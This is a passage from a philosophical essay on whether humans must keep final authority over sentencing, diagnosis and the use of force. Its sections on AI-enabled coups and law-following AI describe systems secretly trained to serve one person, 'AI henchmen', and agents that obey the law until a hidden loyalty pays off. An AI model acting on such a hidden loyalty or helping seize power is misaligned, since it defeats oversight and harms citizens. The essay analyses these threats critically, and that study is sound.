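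The examples show that fear of blame can lead people to hide the outcomes they are supposed to learn from, but not that feelings are unimportant. Toyota also began to treat its workers' expertise with respect, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from dropping blame. A controller who has nearly let two aircraft collide can feel shaken without anyone getting angry. Vallor and Vierkant claim only that blame improves people when it is neither exaggerated nor misdirected, and blame at the old Toyota doesn't fit that description well.

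Gogoshin concedes that a robot could not feel guilty and that nobody could really forgive it. But she argues that we already live alongside people who can't give us the response we want, including some with addiction or mental disorders, and that institutions could make amends on behalf of both these people and robots. This is a good reason not to expel robots from the moral community, but a much weaker reason to put them in charge of anyone. Most of us would be uneasy about a human judge incapable of remorse. But much of that unease is about what such a person might do, and in the sentencing case we know that the program's sentences are better than the judge's.

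### Retraining and remorse

Engineers can retrain an AI system that has made a mistake, and Gogoshin says that AIs, unlike humans, "can be readily reformed". So the capacity to be changed, taken literally, doesn't distinguish people from machines. Anyone who uses it to deny machines final authority has to explain why retraining is the wrong kind of change.

Suppose an appeal court decides that the robber should have received three years, but by then he has served five. If the judge passed the sentence, she is appalled by the ruling, whereas if the program passed it, the engineers add the ruling to its training data. In some respects retraining is better. Engineers can test whether it did more good than harm before releasing the new version, and the correction reaches every court that uses the program. The judge's remorse can improve only her own decisions, and it might make her too lenient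 with the next robber.

But remorse can begin with the decider, since a judge can see for herself that something has gone wrong, sometimes before anyone complains, and may come to think that the law is at fault. Before a program is retrained, someone else ordinarily has to notice the bad outcome and decide what the program should learn from it. In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, Van Grunsven (2026) thinks that courts would lose something if AI replaced judges. Judges mature as people, she argues, and meeting a defendant face to face can stop a judge from treating him as one more instance of a rule. Engineers might program a machine to update its values, but she sees limits to this. She quotes the legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, who ask whether governments and programmers could agree on the updates, and what would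 be lost in turning them into code.

Some of the change that van Grunsven values doesn't require anyone to be moved. As she notes, courts also change because new judges replace old ones. A court can replace a program too. Meeting people doesn't reliably improve judges either. Van Grunsven cites a count in which employers won 92% of court cases in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act came into force. The count doesn't show how many of the disabled workers should have won, but she takes it as a sign that judges' own ways of seeing people can undo what a law was meant to achieve.

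Remorse is also about the past in a way that retraining isn't. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders may be horrified, but the driver feels something they don't, which Williams called agent-regret, because he is the one who killed the child. People will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would think something was wrong with him if he agreed too quickly.

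The driver has no mistake to correct, so his agent-regret is not a way of learning. He might visit the parents or try to make amends, knowing how little that can do. Retraining an AI includes no such attempt, and it does nothing for the man who served two years too many in prison.

Still, it doesn't follow that only beings capable of agent-regret should drive lorries. If driverless lorries killed half as many children, few parents would want human drivers back so that someone would feel terrible afterwards. The Sapir essay accepts that driverless cars may be morally appropriate, because a driver has no time to deliberate in an emergency, whereas a commander planning a strike does. But that difference in deliberation before the act can't explain why feelings afterwards should matter more in the commander's case, since the lorry driver has them too. An argument from agent-regret to human final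 authority would have to show that the people affected by a decision are entitled to a decision-maker who can feel such regret.

### What the decider owes the person

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that they are entitled to something close to this, even if human experts would agree with every decision the machine made. She starts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect we owe someone simply as a person. The robber is entitled to it even if he has done nothing to earn anyone's admiration.

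Susienka thinks that in a high-stakes decision this respect requires someone to bear the moral weight. A person bears it by endorsing the judgment about this particular man as her own, aware of what it will mean for his life. A judge who reads out "six years" because that is what the screen shows has not borne that weight, even if six years is the right sentence. Susienka writes that settling another person's fate "ought not leave us cold". She applies this mainly to people whose roles already give them duties to each other, such as judges and defendants or doctors and patients, and to decisions that leave time for thought.

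Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She leaves the choice of cases to public debate and sets aside whether existing law already grants such a right. Her main reason is that respect for people as equals has to come from someone. She argues that a program would not meet this requirement even if it treated every defendant alike, because it would not recognise any of them as an equal.

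Susienka also complains that an AI reaches its conclusions from data about other people, so it might judge her by her zip code or her parents' actions, and she thinks she deserves a judgment about her own case. This objection is less convincing. The program in the sentencing case reads the man's whole file, and a judge who finds his apology sincere is also drawing on other defendants she has met. Susienka adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but a patient who hears that nine in ten people survive an operation has surely learned something about her own prospects.

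Another reason is the effect on people who hand over their decisions. The philosopher John Dewey thought that democracies start to break down when citizens lose their sense of "effective responsibility", and Susienka fears that AI will cause this loss. People who no longer apply the law to anyone may stop asking whether it is a good law. A judge who has to give two years to a teenager who only held the door for the robbers may begin to doubt the two-year minimum, but perhaps nobody will if a program imposes the sentence. This worry would remain even if the teenager were happy for the program to decide, because it isn't about what anyone owes him.

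Susienka names John Tasioulas (2022) and Aziz Huq (2020) as advocates of a right to a human decision. But Huq found no general justification for such a right and preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

A right to a human decision would not guarantee what Susienka wants. The official with the numbered list is human, and she bears no weight. A legislature can require a hearing and a signature, but it can't make a judge care. A judge might also bear the weight without having final authority. Suppose the program passes sentence, and a judge then reads the file, meets the man, explains the six years to him and listens to his answer. Susienka would say that she is merely reporting a result unless she endorses it. But she might study the case and sincerely endorse the sentence. She would lack only the power to refuse. If she never would have refused, it is hard to see how much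 more respect she would have shown the man by having that power.

### Moral judgment without experience

Susienka rejects the view that a machine could bear the weight itself, citing a 2015 argument about autonomous weapons by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. They argue that moral judgment requires at least one of four abilities. The first is wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles, her verdicts on cases and her background beliefs until they fit together. The others are perceiving certain facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, and having moral experiences that feel a certain way. They hold that robots can't have any of these abilities, even in principle. If they are right, a weapon that spares the same civilians as a conscientious soldier would still not have made a moral judgment. Gogoshin cites them for the claim that a moral agent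 must act for the right reasons, and that doing so requires consciousness.

Of the abilities on the list, only having moral experiences obviously requires feeling. Current language models can revise a principle when shown a case that it handles badly, or at least they can write as though they had. Anyone who denies that this is reflective equilibrium needs to explain what is missing, and if the answer is always consciousness, the list comes down to one item. The civilians care far more about whether the weapon fires than about why it does.

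### Preferring the correct diagnosis

Patients could make a similar reply to Susienka. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has perhaps disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour turns out to be malignant, and the patient dies.

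By Susienka's standard, the radiologist did something wrong because he suppressed his own judgment in the belief that the AI knew best. Yet if he always trusted himself over the system, he would misdiagnose more patients. Someone choosing a radiologist, without knowing which one's mistake would affect her, would have good reason to choose the one who defers. Many patients would care more about whether the diagnosis was correct than about how hard the doctor had struggled with it.

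Susienka can accept some of this. She grants that using AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered. She also says that people who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and she doesn't mean to stop them. But if the person whose fate is at stake can waive a human decision, her argument from respect shows only that he should be able to insist on one, not that the decision must stay with humans.

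The reply is also stronger for diagnoses than for decisions. A diagnosis is a statement of fact, and the patient can usually choose her own treatment after hearing it, so neither the doctor nor the machine has final authority over her. She can take the diagnosis from a machine and still want a doctor to break the news. Ng's unconscious patient can't choose anything, and the robber doesn't get to choose his sentence. Someone else has to decide for them, so they have a greater need for whatever respect a decider can show.

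Lang and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies should voluntarily take on some responsibility for deaths like this one, even for things that aren't strictly their fault. They think this would make using such systems permissible. It would also give the family someone to talk to, which is much of what the patient with the automated diagnosis lacked. But if four parties share the responsibility, each may assume another has called the family.

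### Sparing people tragic choices

Those who argue for human deciders think the weight of a decision is worth preserving, but the philosopher John Danaher has argued that people can benefit from being relieved of it. Some choices are tragic because the decider fails someone whatever she does. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may be haunted by her choice for years, even if she chose as well as anyone could have, and families who decide for unconscious relatives can carry a similar burden. If a machine makes the choice instead, there may be nobody to blame for it, and Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome this.

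Anyone who values the doctor's distress only because it improves her will struggle to defend it here, since she made no mistake, has little to learn, and may be driven out of medicine. On Susienka's argument, the distress still matters because the patient who goes without the ventilator deserves someone who feels the gravity of refusing him. But that is a lot to ask of doctors, who would sleep badly for years to show a respect that an unconscious patient would never know he had received.

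It is also uncertain how much of the choice a machine takes away. Lang and colleagues discuss a hospital that uses AI to run a weighted lottery for scarce resources. On a view they attribute to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, the clinicians are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. Similarly, if a hospital committee tells a program to favour younger patients, its members have made the tragic choice themselves, but earlier than a doctor would have and about strangers. They will probably sleep better than the doctor would have, which is a real gain, but they may also have given the choice less thought because they never had to meet the patients.

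### If machines could feel

Vallor and Vierkant's claim that blame can't reach the machine itself depends on AI having no feelings, as does the claim that retraining leaves out remorse. Vallor and Vierkant's claim about the people behind the machine doesn't depend on this, because a company could divide up its work so that nobody answers to the patient, whether or not its software had feelings.

Susienka's case depends partly on this view. She describes AI as lacking emotion and self-consciousness, and says it does not share the vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. But she adds that even if an AI could bear the moral weight, it would lack the obligations that humans have to one another, and we would still have to ask whether to hand ours over. Her worry about citizens losing the habit of judging would also remain.

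The point about obligations is harder to defend than it looks. A human judge doesn't know the robber and has no special duties to him until she takes office. If a machine really could feel the gravity of sending him to prison and regret a wrong sentence, it isn't clear why it couldn't take on the same duties by holding the same office. Someone who still refused it final authority would be close to saying that only humans may judge humans.

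We are more likely to be unsure whether a machine feels anything. Suppose the program apologises to the man who served two years too many, and experts disagree about whether it feels any remorse. Vallor and Vierkant point out that language models, like people, often make up explanations for their own mistakes, so asking the program wouldn't settle the question. The man couldn't tell whether his anger affected anyone. Engineers might try to remove the doubt by building a judge that anger could hurt. If they succeeded, the machine could suffer, and Danaher's reason for sparing doctors tragic choices would apply to it too.

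## The view that human refusal is needed as a check on irreversible force and power

Nobody can seize a country alone. Someone has to drive the tanks, guard the prisoners and keep the power stations running, and most of these people will have to live in the country that results. Sometimes they refuse, as in August 1991, when hardliners trying to save the Soviet Union detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, balked at storming the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

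Some writers on AI fear that replacing such people with machines would remove this check, perhaps permanently. Their argument is a prediction about what rulers will do once they no longer need anyone's help, so it doesn't depend on what anyone owes a defendant or on whether a machine can feel remorse.

### How machines could remove the check

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a fast version in their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AXRP's interview with Davidson, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI. A plotter without AI has to recruit people, and anyone he approaches might refuse or report him. But a head of state whose army consists mostly of AI systems needs to recruit hardly anyone, provided the systems obey him.

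The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might insist that military systems answer to him personally, which could look like ordinary command until he gave an illegal order. Someone at the company that builds the systems might secretly train them to serve him, and the systems might pass this loyalty on if they help build their successors. Or a few people might have sole access to systems that plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone else's.

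Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower version of this danger that requires no plot. They argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work in government and serve in the army. Security forces restrain a government because it can't do too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, and because soldiers can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance might let the police stop a protest before it begins. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

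Citizens can lose their influence over the state through steps that each have a respectable motive. A country might automate its army because its rival has, and its tax office because machines are cheaper. By the time citizens want their influence back, the state may no longer need anything from them, so they couldn't regain it by going on strike or refusing to serve. That is why Kulveit and colleagues call the loss effectively irreversible.

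This forecast could be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Democracy survived earlier inventions that let fewer soldiers control more people, such as the machine gun, but a machine gun still needed a soldier to fire it, and that soldier could refuse.

Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't show that a human must have final authority. Suppose a president commands a fully automated army that never fires without his approval. A human makes every decision to use force, but the check is gone because there are no soldiers who could refuse. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people still vote and politicians still sign the laws. So the argument supports needing the cooperation of *many* people, most of whom have no final authority over anything. A soldier can't decide what the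 army does, but if enough soldiers refuse to shoot, their commander can't use it.

### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known story of a human check on irreversible force is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

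Petrov explained his decision in several later interviews. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had a funny feeling in his gut, but he also gave reasons. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, because the other side could still retaliate. The warning system was new and he didn't trust it, and the ground radars hadn't picked anything up. He also admitted that he was never certain and put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

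These reasons are about evidence, and a program could use all of them. Engineers could have written a rule that a launch of fewer than ten missiles counts as doubtful until radar confirms it. Petrov's advantage was that he thought of this when the system's builders apparently hadn't.

These reasons don't include his own stakes, though those may still have influenced him. If the missiles were real, he would probably die whatever he reported. If they weren't, reporting an attack might start a war that would kill him. So a man who cared only about his own survival would have called it a false alarm however strong the evidence was. He would have been right that night, but he would have given the same answer during a real attack.

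Petrov didn't refuse an order either. He had no power to launch anything, and his job was to advise his superiors, who might have recognized the false alarm themselves. He doubted a machine, and he thought another officer might not have. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were all professional soldiers trained to obey, whereas he'd had a civilian education. If he was right, the story supports having him in the bunker more than having just any human there.

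### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Some accounts blame the ship's computerised combat system, Aegis. The military analyst P. W. Singer writes in *Wired for War* (2009) that the system registered the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the computer over the evidence.

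The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found nearly the opposite. Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but sailors in the control room told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One of them had picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, and the crew then seem to have interpreted what they saw as the attack they expected. The inquiry blamed stress and unconscious distortion of the data. The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time, and the captain had only minutes to decide.

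The Navy was investigating its own ship, so its report should be read with some caution. Critics later argued that the large screens should have shown the aircraft's altitude and whether it was climbing, which would make the design partly to blame. But if the recorded data are right, crew members had accurate information and misread it because they were frightened. They believed they were about to die, so they had as much personal stake in the decision as anyone could have. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate that was not in the gunfight, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

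Aegis recorded the altitude correctly, but this doesn't show that the machine should have had final authority. Nobody had left the decision to fire to Aegis, so we don't know whether it would have held its fire. A program with a rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft that came too close might have killed the same 290 people even with the correct altitude.

### People who obey

We can't infer from Petrov or the *Vincennes* how often people refuse to use force when they should, and the record is discouraging. In July 1942 the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, told his men they were to kill the Jews of the village of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward. Others avoided the shooting later that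 day, but most took part, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people.

A defender of the check can reply that the policemen weren't going to live under the result. They were killing foreigners they had been taught to despise, whereas the Alpha officers would have been killing fellow Muscovites. That seems right, but it shows how narrow the protection is. It works best for people the soldiers think of as their own, and worst for foreigners and despised minorities, who are often in the most danger.

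Even when people refuse, they may not stop the use of force. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to impose martial law on the protesters. The authorities court-martialled and imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops in. A ruler needs only enough people to obey, and he can usually replace the first few who refuse.

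The check is therefore unreliable, but removing it could still be a disaster. A ruler who knows that his soldiers *might* refuse has to be more careful about what he orders. Most of the coups this prevented would be missing from the historical record because nobody attempted them.

### Machines that refuse

If human refusal is valuable but rare, perhaps engineers can build AI that refuses more dependably. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes uses such as government should serve whoever employs them but refuse to break the law on that person's behalf. They call agents without this constraint "AI henchmen".

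O'Keefe and colleagues accept most of the argument from refusal. They think that a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce is a significant safeguard against tyranny, and that AI henchmen would weaken it. Human officials also obey the law partly because they could go to prison or be sued. These penalties would not deter an AI henchman, whose main reason to obey the law would be to keep its boss out of trouble.

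They give the example of a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner for being rude to a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden. But if an AI agent runs the prison and forges the same note, he can't sue it, because it isn't a legal person. He can't sue the medical staff either, because they believed the note. Where the state is also immune, he has nobody to sue.

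O'Keefe and colleagues would disqualify any AI agent that isn't demonstrably law-following, rather than insist on human wardens. The law already bars some lawbreakers from government jobs. They don't rule out banning AI agents from parts of government, but they doubt it would often be wise, because governments would lose the benefits, might fall behind foreign rivals, and might need trusted AI to oversee untrusted AI.

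A machine that refused illegal orders would have some advantages over people. It would have no career to protect, and it wouldn't join a massacre out of shame at leaving the killing to its comrades. But O'Keefe and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to guarantee such behavior, and that current training methods often fail. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the law could accommodate such agents, since it already recognizes comparable actors that aren't full legal persons, but doubts that engineers can make the agents' obedience last. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, ask governments to verify, before they give agents any power, that the agents will obey the law even when told not to. This would be hard to verify, because an agent with a secret loyalty would presumably obey the law until breaking it served that loyalty.

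Machine refusals would also be less independent of one another than human ones. If an illegal order needs fifty people, and each independently has a one in twenty chance of refusing, the chance that all fifty obey is only about 8%. Real soldiers influence one another, so the true figure would be higher. Fifty copies of one model are closer to a single decider. An army of copies would all refuse together, unless someone had found a way around the refusal, in which case they would all obey.

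### Who controls what it refuses

A government can threaten or indoctrinate a soldier, but it can't change his conscience overnight the way a software update can change a machine. Someone has to choose what a machine will refuse to do, and whoever can later change that choice has much of the power that soldiers used to have through their ability to refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues would leave the choice to the law, which the public can at least vote on, because they think a company's own values would be less legitimate. They cite Google's image generator, which the company had tuned for diversity. In 2024 it produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics asked whose values Google was building into its products.

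But the people who seize power often rewrite the law. A president with a compliant legislature could pass an emergency act that allows him to jail his opponents, and a machine that followed the law would help him do it. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the law permits many immoral acts and sometimes requires them. The law is also unclear when a check on power is most needed. If a president postpones an election and a court has yet to rule on it, the machine must follow somebody's reading of the constitution. It is hardly a check on the president if it follows his own lawyers' reading, but if it follows its own, a machine has final authority over whether the election goes ahead.

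Human soldiers face the same difficulty, and many of them get the law wrong, but they do so in different ways, so nobody can control all of their judgments by changing one program. A government could get some of the same protection by buying systems from several companies and giving courts and the legislature a say in every update. This would be more expensive, and a ruler planning a coup would oppose it as inefficient.

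### What states have promised

Most governments say that people should stay in control of force, but they have promised much less. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping to it. It also covers only the decision to launch. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a reported missile attack has final authority, but his decision will depend heavily on early-warning systems like the one Petrov worked in.

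The UN General Assembly went further in 2025 with a resolution demanding human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Four of the states whose systems matter most, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France, voted against it. The American, British and French governments had said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of launch decisions, so the votes against the resolution don't show that these states want machines to launch missiles. They may have objected to its wider scope or to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals.

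American policy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, doesn't require a person to approve each target. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets. *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, criticizes the wording as vague. Vague wording is useful because a missile-defense gun that must fire within seconds needs different rules from a drone hunting a person through a city, but it also means that somebody could consider nearly any arrangement appropriate.

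Most states want binding rules. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* ("Countries face the challenge of regulating 'killer robots'") reports that 163 states voted at the United Nations on 29 October 2026 for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. Five states opposed it (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus), and nine abstained, including China, which says it favors a binding agreement once conditions are ripe.

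The matter then went to Geneva, where the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal. On 21 November they agreed to spend two years working out an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the others accepted "develop". The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners quoted in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called the agreement a watered-down mandate.

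Even a strong treaty from Geneva would do little about coups, because the convention covers armed conflict but not riots or other disturbances short of war. A government that used machines to clear protesters from its own capital might not violate any commitment described here.

### "Never" and "not until reliable"

People who want the same rule about autonomous weapons often want it for different reasons. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Better engineering could in principle answer that objection, but the Red Cross would also ban any autonomous weapon aimed directly at people, however predictable it was. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asks for much the same two bans, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The absolute ban on weapons aimed at people fits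 the idea, found in the Lieber Institute's *Life, Love & Lethality* (2023), that taking a life is an intrinsically human act.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how much the reason someone gives can matter. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He said the company had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

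Earlier that day the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal. He also wrote that it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

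According to these statements, neither side was then asking for a fully autonomous weapon, but they disagreed about who should write the rule. The Pentagon has a point that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how a country defends itself. Yet "all lawful purposes" lets the government judge what is lawful, and the argument for human refusal is about governments that judge this badly or dishonestly. A company that won't supply a weapon is in a position rather like Xu's, and the government can replace it much as China's leaders replaced him.

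Amodei's stated objection to the weapons was that they were not yet reliable. It would lapse once someone proved them reliable, though proving that is hard. Someone who thinks machines must never kill people would find his offer of help alarming. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published that January, Amodei had also worried that a handful of people might operate an army of drones without needing anyone else's cooperation. Making drones more reliable wouldn't address that worry and may make it worse, because drones that never miss their targets would be more useful to a dictator.

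The argument from refusal therefore supports neither "never" nor "not until reliable", at least if reliable means accurate. It doesn't apply to a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, since nobody can take over a country with one. It would rule out a perfectly accurate army under one man's control, but it might allow the same army if the machines couldn't move until a hundred officers, each free to refuse, had turned their keys. American missile crews already follow a small version of this rule, since no single officer can launch. Waiting for a hundred keys would take too long in a surprise attack, but a government that wants to send an army into its own capital usually has time to wait.

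## The view that decision-makers should be chosen by their results

On the reliability view, final authority should go to whoever makes the right decision most often, as long as there are adequate checks, because people most need decisions about them to be right. A robber who should have received three years and gets six loses three years of his life, whoever passed the sentence. Patients who can choose a surgeon look at how earlier patients did. An official who knowingly keeps a worse decision-maker is choosing extra mistakes that other people will suffer for.

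### A blind contest for judges

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Volokh (2019) applies this view to appointing judges. In his proposed test, ten judges of average ability and one program each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. Volokh names the test after John Henry, the legendary American railroad worker who beat a steam drill in a race and died of the effort. His victory made no difference to the railroad, because it couldn't hire a whole team of workers as good as he was. Likewise, a program only has to match the people who would otherwise do the job. For the Supreme Court, those people would be respected appellate judges.

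Volokh approaches AI judges in stages. At first the program writes opinions to a judge's instructions, and later it also recommends the result. If judges almost never need to change its drafts, and a blind panel finds its opinions at least as persuasive as human ones, he would promote it and give it final authority, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and relies on an overall judgment of her work instead of checking each brief. Volokh accepts that this would usually require changing the constitution, and he suggests trying AI first in arbitration, where both sides can consent. A judge who never changes the drafts may have stopped reading them carefully, so the argument has to rest mainly on the blind comparison.

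### Persuasiveness and correctness

The panel reports which opinions persuaded it, not which are correct. Volokh chose this criterion because experts disagree about what is correct, and a single expert may find several answers defensible. A reader can still say whether an opinion led her to agree with its result, even when the result is a matter of discretion, such as the length of a criminal sentence. Volokh distinguishes being persuaded by an argument from admiring how well it is made, which people often do without accepting its conclusion.

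He also bases the program's design on this criterion. The program writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, estimates how persuasive each opinion is, and chooses the result whose opinion scores highest. In the sentencing case, it might write nine opinions, one for each whole number of years from two to ten, and issue the one that scored best.

A persuasive opinion can be wrong, and the people it persuades are the least likely to notice. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates, and that we can't reasonably ask an opinion to do more than convince them. But we can ask for more whenever someone can check the answer. Volokh does this himself for questions of fact, where he would use recorded testimony from witnesses the organizers know to be lying or telling the truth. He also concedes that when a ruling depends on predicting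 its effects, a program might win only because the panel predicts badly.

Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, suggests a comparison that a program couldn't win by good writing alone. Appeal courts review some lower-court decisions, so one could test whether a program or a lower-court judge agrees more often with the appeal judges' results. This treats the appeal judges' results as correct, just as the sentencing case does with those of a panel of senior judges, so it can't show that a program is better than the appeal judges.

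### Compassion and hacking

Volokh judges compassion by results, as he does everything else. If we want compassionate judgments, the panel can pick the ones it finds most compassionate, and if the program wins, he doesn't think it matters that the program feels nothing. He compares it to a program that translates poetry. If the translation moves its readers, they have no reason to mind that the program felt nothing.

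They might mind, though. A widow may feel cheated if she learns that a program wrote the kindest condolence letter she received, even though the words are the same, because she took the letter as a sign that somebody was sorry. A judge's expression of sympathy is a bit like that letter. But the robber cares far more about the length of his sentence than about sympathy, and if compassion would have shortened it by a year, he has good reason to want that year off even from a machine.

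Of the practical problems, Volokh takes hacking most seriously. A criminal has to bribe judges one at a time, but someone who secretly altered a program might control every case in a state, and the change could stay hidden until a particular kind of case came up. Litigants might also find wording that makes the program rule for them without good reason. A rich litigant could search for it by running thousands of versions of his case. Publishing the program would help both critics and cheats find such faults. One of Volokh's remedies is to have several independently written programs vote.

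He tentatively concludes that these problems don't rule out AI judges, partly because he expects armies, which will face the same problems, to find solutions. The contest can't confirm that hope, because it tests the program only as it was on the day.

Volokh also allows a large exception. If people don't want a machine to settle disputes about their most important values, such as those over abortion, an all-human council could review its rulings in those cases. He thinks the program would still do about 90% of a chief justice's job. But whether a robber deserves four years or six is also a question about values, so someone could accept the exception and apply it to every serious criminal sentence.

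### How much human judges disagree

Volokh often reminds readers that human judges don't set a very high standard. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, which is error in a consistent direction, from noise, which is variation between judgments that ought to agree. If one judge gives every robber a year too many and another gives every robber a year too few, their average is right, but every robber gets the wrong sentence, and luck determines whether it is too long or too short.

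Human judgment also varies with things that have nothing to do with the case. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the order in which people receive the evidence affects their judgments in criminal cases, and that judges are susceptible to this too.

A program that treats identical files identically would remove this kind of luck. Language models don't do this by default, since they can answer the same question differently on different occasions. A program can also be consistent but inaccurate. If it sentenced every robber to ten years, it would have no noise, but many of the sentences could be wrong.

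### The bail study

The best-known evidence that a program can be more accurate than judges comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) trained a program on past New York City cases to predict which defendants would commit a crime if released. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to return to court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.

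According to the main results, which Hasday quotes, the program could have cut crime by between 14.4% and 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed between 18.5% and 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. National data showed a similar pattern. Hasday also quotes Jongbin Jung and colleagues, who analyzed over 100,000 decisions in a large city and concluded that even a simple rule would let judges detain half as many defendants with no appreciable rise in the number who missed court.

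All such figures are open to doubt because no data can show what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose the program would have released a man whom a judge jailed. His file makes him look harmless, but the judge may have seen him threaten someone in the courtroom.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing judges. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others did. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because they knew how these people had behaved after release. They had the program choose which of them to add to those already jailed, until the number in jail matched that of the stricter judges. The program chose better than the stricter judges had. The researchers didn't need the missing outcomes, because the program only jailed more people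 and never released anyone. But the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the program released someone whom even the lenient judges had jailed.

Good decisions also require more than accurate predictions. A judge might release a risky defendant because, if jailed, he would lose his job and his children would lose their home. If he then missed court, her decision would be counted as a mistake in the study, though she may have known the risk and thought it worth taking.

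### Three hundred more people

Suppose that judges pass the wrong sentence in 8% of cases and the program does so in 5% (these numbers are invented), and that every wrong sentence is two years too long. In 10,000 cases, the judges would give 800 people the wrong sentence and the program would give 500 people the wrong sentence. Keeping the judges would therefore mean that 300 more people each spend two extra years in prison, or 600 years in total.

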